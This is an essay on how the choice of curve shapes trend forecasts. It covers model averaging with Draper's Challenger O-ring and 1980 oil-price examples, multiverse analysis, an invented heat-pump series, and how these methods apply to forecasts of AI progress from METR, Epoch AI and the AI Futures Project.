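Epoch AI's scores support the first half of this argument. OpenAI's best score rose by about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 15 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose by 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 14 from then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last models of each stretch, but Anthropic's scores show little sign of the break that is clear in OpenAI's. The second half of the argument is harder to test. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 speed-up, and attributes most of the *current* pace to AI on the basis of the redacted evidence.

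Anthropic's series may show either a change of pace or a single jump. In April 2026 the company previewed Mythos, a new and stronger family of models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. When METR's internal models are added, that reading no longer fits, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

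dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos *and* a new slope afterwards. The data fit that quite well with a slope only 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new slope starts ten weeks later. The Opus models taken alone rise by 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models at 27 to 29, and the two lines would soon cross. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos, in which case their slope is temporary. Which models belong in the series therefore changes the answer almost as much as the choice of curve.

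### Why the measures disagree

The trend in OpenAI's loss broke sharply in early 2026, according to a METR research note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, reported by Techkoll. Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in METR's November update, has a break at that date. METR had expected one, because a base model's loss probably reflects at least part of what makes a model capable.

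The note's proposed explanation is that models also differ in how much they gain from extra output tokens, which let them write out more steps. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model hardly changes. OpenAI's models have had different mixtures of the two strengths over time, and both indexes let a model write as much as it needs. An index can therefore keep rising in a straight line while one source of progress speeds up and the other slows down. METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and this explanation is possible but not established.

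The years before 2026 fit the idea. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan explains that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, does not affect this loss. So in 2024 the ECI rose faster while OpenAI's loss was flat, and in 2026 the loss fell faster while the ECI's growth did not speed up. WeirdML V2, which restricts attempts and tools, had no break in 2024. Gains from longer work should show least on this kind of test.

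A point on the ECI also has no natural size, so stretching the scale differently would straighten some smooth bends and create others. A jump or a sudden kink would survive any smooth stretching, but a gradual acceleration might not. dprkay suggests that indexes like this may drift towards straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do. Loss and time horizons have fixed units, so their curvature is easier to interpret, though neither fully measures ability.

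### Jump, new slope or steady acceleration

The nine-observation example shows how hard it is to tell a sudden change in slope from a smooth curve. Suppose the trend becomes steeper halfway through the data. A forecaster who knows the date of the change has an 80% chance of detecting it if the slope increases by about 1.7σ per step. A quadratic fitted to the same points typically differs from the broken line by only 0.3σ, which is far too little to detect. Four steps after the last observation, though, the quadratic is 5.7σ higher. If σ is 0.1 on a natural-log scale, its forecast is 77% higher.

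A jump near the end of the series misleads in the same direction. If the last two of the nine observations lie 2σ above an otherwise straight trend, the estimated curvature rises by 1.3 standard errors, and the quadratic's forecast at $t = 8$ is 4.7σ too high. A strong new family of models can cause such a jump in a chart of AI progress.

Future scores would distinguish the cases sooner than a better fit to existing scores would. The next table uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15. The last row assumes that the pace rose steadily from 15 to 43 over the year to October 2026, averaging 29.

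| What happened after October 2025 | Gain in next 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| A lasting new slope | 7 | 15 | 29 |
| Steadily rising pace | 12 | 25 | 56 |

Epoch AI's intervals for leading models extend about two to five points on either side of the score. If AECI is about as noisy, two or three strong releases by spring 2027 should be enough to tell a steadily rising pace from a return to the old one. They would not be enough to tell a lasting new slope from a jump followed by a moderately faster trend, since those differ by only four points after a year. Saturated benchmarks could also hide an acceleration. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to their limits, so the index will need harder tests just when it is most important to know whether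 the curve is bending.

One or two new base models from OpenAI should help show whether its loss has a lasting new slope, which implies a further fall of about 0.16 in a year, or has finished catching up, which implies a fall of 0.04 to 0.05. If Anthropic and other developers publish their curves regularly, a speed-up in the whole field should appear in several of them at about the same time, whereas delayed scale-ups should appear at different dates and then fade. Testing old and new models with the same fixed budget of output tokens would check METR's explanation of why the indexes and the loss give different results.

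Cotra's argument also implies that the pace is more likely to rise or fall than to stay at a new constant rate. If AI labour is causing the faster pace and ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help must keep growing just to maintain that pace. A constant doubled rate would require that help to grow at exactly the right speed. As of early December 2026, the public data favour some acceleration at Anthropic and in OpenAI's pretraining, but they are not enough to distinguish a new constant slope from one that is still changing.

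## How should a forecast show how much depends on the chosen curve?

The margin of error around a fitted curve accounts for the effect of noise on the curve's parameters, but not for the chance that growth follows another type of curve. Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, pointed out that statisticians often find a model's form by searching the data, then calculate the margin of error under the traditional assumption that they knew the form in advance.

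Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, cites a 1991 simulation by J. L. Adams that measured how searching for a model affects p-values. Adams tried 114 ways of building a regression on artificial data in which the predictors were unrelated to the outcome, so the p-values should have averaged 0.5. They averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that selected variables automatically, and far below 0.001 for the most opportunistic strategy.

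The statisticians Copas and Eguchi note that people usually take a good fit as a sign that their conclusions are sound, and like simple models partly because these give narrower intervals. The straight line in the nine-observation example has a small standard error, but that error is right only if the trend is straight.

### Six curves for the Challenger's O-rings

Draper recommends fitting several plausible curves, weighting them by how well the data support them, and including the differences between their forecasts in the stated uncertainty. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a cold launch in January 1986 because the rubber O-rings in a booster joint failed. Engineers had data from 23 earlier flights with six joints each, which gave 138 observations of whether an O-ring had eroded. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31 °F, and no earlier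 shuttle had launched below 53 °F.

Draper fitted six curves for the chance of erosion at each temperature. The logistic, the probit and the complementary log-log are similar S-shaped formulas.

| Curve | Average estimate of the chance of erosion at 31 °F | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 97% | 28.2% |
| Logistic | 90% | 28.6% |
| Probit | 85% | 30.0% |
| Logistic, with leak-test pressure added | 88% | 6.4% |
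| Logistic, with squared temperature added | 54% | 6.3% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

He gave the six curves equal probability beforehand and calculated their weights with a formula closely related to BIC. Apart from the flat line, the curves nearly coincide over the temperatures of the earlier flights and separate only at temperatures with no data.

If curve $i$ has weight $w_i$, an average estimate $m_i$ and a variance $V_i$, the combined variance is

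$$V = \sum_i w_i V_i + \sum_i w_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2, \qquad \bar{m} = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

The first sum is the average uncertainty within each curve, and the second is the disagreement between curves. For the O-rings they are 0.034 and 0.013, a total of 0.047, which is about twice the logistic's variance of 0.023. An earlier analysis that used only the logistic gave a 90% interval of 50% to 100%, while Draper's interval runs from 33% to 100%. The two least supported temperature relationships, the squared one and the flat one, have under 7% of the weight but account for about 80% of the disagreement, so an analyst who drops them will understate how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve.

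The wider interval did not change the conclusion that launching was too dangerous. In Draper's other example, a wider interval might have changed decisions. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios to forecast oil prices. In the reference scenario, the models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread across them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. Governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

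Draper gave the reference scenario a weight of 32% and divided the rest among the other eleven. He also added a term for the error in each model's own forecast, an error the Forum had not estimated. The average rose to $46, and the 90% range widened to $20 to $92. The variance of 895 consists of 354 from the scenarios, 363 from the models and 178 from the added error. The reference scenario's spread had included only the part from the models. The actual price still fell just below the new 1st percentile of $14, so even the improved forecast gave a price that low a probability of only about 1%.

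### Weighting four curves for one series

The same steps work for a short trend. Take an invented series of heat pumps installed each year in one country from 2018 to 2026, in thousands:

$$10,\ 14,\ 15,\ 18,\ 27,\ 30,\ 41,\ 47,\ 70$$

The country replaces about 300,000 heating systems a year, and heat pumps are installed only as replacements, so annual heat pump installations cannot exceed that number. The table shows four families of curves, each fitted by least squares to the logarithms of the data. $K$ is the number of fitted parameters, including the noise variance, and ΔAICc is each family's AICc minus the lowest AICc.

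| Family | $K$ | RSS | ΔAICc | Weight from AICc | Weight from AIC | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 0.048 | 0 | 68% | 45% | 162,000 |
| Logistic, ceiling 300,000 | 3 | 0.059 | 1.8 | 27% | 18% | 126,000 |
| Quadratic on a log scale | 4 | 0.041 | 5.6 | 4% | 36% | 215,000 |
| Simple hyperbola | 3 | 0.167 | 11.2 | 0.3% | 0.2% | Infinite by 2028 |

The weights are Akaike weights, which turn AIC scores into shares. AIC estimates −2 times the log-likelihood that a fitted curve would give to a fresh sample, so $e^{-\text{AIC}/2}$ estimates the likelihood itself. Subtracting the lowest score from all the others leaves the ratios unchanged, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one:

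$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

The value of $e^{-\Delta/2}$ is 1 for the exponential and 0.398, 0.059 and 0.004 for the other three families. These add up to 1.461, so the exponential's weight is 1/1.461, or 68%. A weight is a curve's share of support among the listed curves, not the probability that the curve is true.

The weights are much less reliable than they look. Replacing AICc with AIC raises the quadratic's weight from 4% to 36% with the same data and fits. So a forecaster who reports weights should say which score they used.

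The hyperbola has no finite forecast for 2030, so an average can't include it. Averaging the logarithms of the other three forecasts gives 153,000 with AICc weights, 171,000 with AIC weights and 164,000 with equal weights. These averages are much closer together than the separate forecasts, and earlier evidence on combining forecasts suggests that the average is a sensible central figure.

The range around the average should account for disagreement between the curves. The exponential alone gives a 90% prediction interval of 128,000 to 204,000, which excludes the central forecasts of both the logistic and the quadratic. With AICc weights, Draper's formula gives a range of roughly 112,000 to 208,000, and half of the variance comes from disagreement between the curves. Weighting the curves equally increases the quadratic's influence and widens the range to about 100,000 to 265,000.

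Draper points out that combining forecasts narrows the margin of error only if every forecast is unbiased. Three curves that give 126,000, 162,000 and 215,000 for the same year can't all be unbiased.

### Trying every reasonable analysis

Besides the curve family, the analyst chooses the scale, the start date, how to treat odd observations and which models or products belong in the series. In a multiverse analysis, a term that the psychologist Sara Steegen and her colleagues introduced in 2016, the analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. A specification curve, which Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues developed, plots the results from lowest to highest and shows the choices that produced each result below it.

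Here is a small multiverse for the heat pumps, with forecasts for 2030 from three families and three selections of data.

| Data used | Logistic | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine years | 126,000 | 162,000 | 215,000 |
| Without 2018 | 127,000 | 162,000 | 254,000 |
| Without 2026 | 116,000 | 147,000 | 157,000 |

The nine forecasts range from 116,000 to 254,000, with a median of 157,000. The three lowest all come from the logistic and the two highest from the quadratic, so for most of the table the choice of curve family matters more than the choice of end points. But the quadratic's forecast falls by more than a quarter without the 2026 count, so most of its upward bend depends on one observation.

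A multiverse measures how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Its median is not a best estimate, and the share of results above some level is not a probability. All nine analyses use nearly the same data, and adding five more versions of the logistic would lower the median without any new evidence.

Giving many analysts the same data shows how much the result depends on their choices, without relying on one person's list of options. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ran from 0.89, slightly fewer red cards, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. These teams were estimating an effect inside the data, with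 thousands of observations to constrain them. Analysts forecasting years ahead from ten observations have much more room to differ.

A multiverse can be quite informal. The versions of METR's Anthropic chart that dprkay produced for different selections of models are one example.

### What averaging can't fix

The quality of an average depends on which curves are listed. In the O-ring table, the three similar S-shaped formulas together hold 87% of the weight. If Draper had listed only one of these, the logistic, the squared-temperature curve would have had 15% of the weight instead of 6%. Listing near-duplicates reduces the weight on every other curve, and the weighting formula doesn't correct for this.

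A missing curve is worse, because it has a weight of zero whatever the data show. Draper advises looking for curves that the data leave plausible but whose forecasts differ a lot from that of the best fit. For the heat pumps, this means including one curve that bends up and one that bends down. Adding the Gompertz is less urgent if the logistic is already included. Draper accepts that this approach can't cover something nobody imagines, such as the 1973 oil embargo several years before it happened. He also doesn't think reserving some probability for "other" solves the problem, since nobody knows how much to reserve or what that share should forecast.

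Forecasters who know their subject well may object to weights that ignore this knowledge. Equal weights treat a curve with a known mechanism like one added to complete the list, and Akaike weights reward only the fit. In the heat-pump example, the logistic fits worse than the exponential and gets less than half its weight, yet the ceiling of 300,000 is a fact and the exponential passes it in 2033. A forecaster can use such knowledge by setting prior weights openly, as Draper did for the oil scenarios, and changing them to see how the result changes. Draper tried quite different probabilities and reached similar conclusions. He also says that readers should at least see each curve's forecast and weight, so that they can judge the combined result themselves. I would treat that as the minimum for any average, but when the weights are guesses, a bare list of forecasts serves readers better.

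A long list of forecasts can also leave a decision-maker unsure what to do. The Energy Modeling Forum produced 120 price paths, and many readers looked only at the reference scenario. Draper admits that wider margins are unpopular because hedging is hard work, and asks whether it is worse to widen them now or to miss the truth later. It is more practical to sort the forecasts by the decision they support. Suppose a grid operator has to strengthen its network if installations will pass 140,000 a year by 2030. Only the logistic forecast stays below that level, so the operator needs to know how reliable its ceiling is, and can ignore the difference between the forecasts of 162,000 and 215,000.

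### One parameter in the AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets the choice of curve with a single adjustable number. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The model starts from METR's time horizons and estimates when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

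The number, $d$, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the first doubling takes one unit of this progress, the following ones take $d$, $d^2$ and so on. When $d$ is below 1 the units add up to a finite total:

$$1 + d + d^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-d}$$

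If each doubling of the time horizon takes $d$ times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time whenever $d$ is below 1. That time is 12.5 times the length of the first doubling for a $d$ of 0.92, and 6.7 times for a $d$ of 0.85. Growth is exponential when $d$ is 1 and slower than exponential when $d$ is above 1. Draper would call this continuous model expansion, because one parameter covers a range of curves and the forecaster can give it a probability distribution instead of choosing a value.

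With the model's default settings, raising $d$ from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a faster set of assumptions, raising $d$ from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. In a January 2026 note, METR called the model highly sensitive to this parameter, "which we have little data on", and said that changing it can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

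The project defends a $d$ below 1 with an argument that Kwa and colleagues also made, that an AI able to match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. A reader objected that any finite system has a finite horizon, however long. One of the project's authors replied on AI Futures Project's blog that exponentials are generally more common, but that this trend is an exception.

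Accumulating errors are a reason to doubt that the horizon will become infinite. Suppose an AI makes a fatal mistake with a small, constant probability $\varepsilon$ in each hour's worth of work. It completes a task of $t$ hours with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so its 50% horizon is about $0.69/\varepsilon$. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. It becomes infinite only if errors stop completely. Which account is right depends on whether long tasks are hard for AI mainly because they need more skill or because they have more steps, and METR's tasks mix the two.

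Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote in December 2025 that he was quite nervous about relying so much on METR's trend. He reported that switching to an exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But an exponential with the faster recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030, so the doubling time he assumed for the exponential mattered almost as much as the choice of curve. He leaned against reading the recent speed-up as the start of superexponential growth, because other benchmarks had sped up too and companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they could not do forever. The public version of the model lets readers set $d$, which is better than most published forecasts offer.

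By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a causal argument for slower growth, in which the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, it forecasts a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation does. Together, the two causal arguments widen the list of curves, although knowledge of causes should narrow it.

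### How the project's forecasts moved

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence went from 2027 at the start of 2025 to December 2030 a year later. His co-author Eli Lifland's median went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035. Both medians then moved earlier again. The table shows their median dates for the Automated Coder.

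| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The curve family explains little of the April change in timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to new data and to a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one.

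In August the project stopped relying on the time horizon alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list the disagreement over superexponential growth among that method's "huge weaknesses". They added two other methods of forecasting the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue, and each author chose weights for the three. They gave the most weight to the method based on programmers' speed-up, which depends less on the shape of the curve.

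With Kokotajlo's settings, the three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since one person chose all the settings. In a footnote to the update, the authors acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. They also still disagreed widely about how late the date could be, with Kokotajlo's 90th percentile at April 2030 and Lifland's at October 2070.

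Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had assigned that a less than 4% chance of happening by November. Their model already varied $d$ and many other parameters, but its range was still too narrow, much like that of Draper's combined oil forecast.

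They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder, during 2027, assuming companies do not deliberately slow down. They also publish the date each method gives. Extending the speed-up reported by AI company staff gives mid-2028. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gives late 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the parameters. The old model, restricted to the simulated runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

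This is a good way to report a forecast, but the spread of about sixteen months understates the uncertainty. The methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, and the last one uses runs to which the same model gave a very low probability in August. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so it is of little help in estimating how quickly an AI that excels at research would match top experts in every other field. That step comes after all the curves, so giving more weight to a steeper one can't settle the question.

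### A reporting template

A forecaster can show most of this in one small table. It should give the scale, the curve families tried, what the forecaster left out and why, the forecast under each family, the date when the forecasts start to diverge, and an observation that would distinguish between them. Here is the table for the heat pumps.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scale | Logarithms, because counts vary around the trend by about 8% of their level |
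| Families tried | Exponential; logistic with a ceiling of 300,000; quadratic on a log scale; simple hyperbola |
| Exclusions | The hyperbola, which fits worst and becomes infinite before 2028. No years left out, but without 2026 the quadratic's forecast for 2030 drops to 157,000 |
| Forecast for 2028 | Logistic 91,000; exponential 102,000; quadratic 118,000 |
| Forecast for 2030 | Logistic 126,000; exponential 162,000; quadratic 215,000 |
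| Where they part | 2029, the first year in which neighbouring forecasts differ by more than twice the noise |
| Separating observation | The 2029 count: below about 117,000 favours the logistic, above about 142,000 the quadratic, and anything between them the exponential |

The forecaster should write down the last row before the 2029 count arrives, because afterwards it is easy to explain why any count fits the favoured curve. The thresholds are halfway between neighbouring forecasts on a log scale. Even if growth exactly follows the fitted exponential, noise will push the 2029 count below 117,000 about one time in seven. Using the 2030 count, with a threshold set the same way, reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting the exponential to about one in sixteen.
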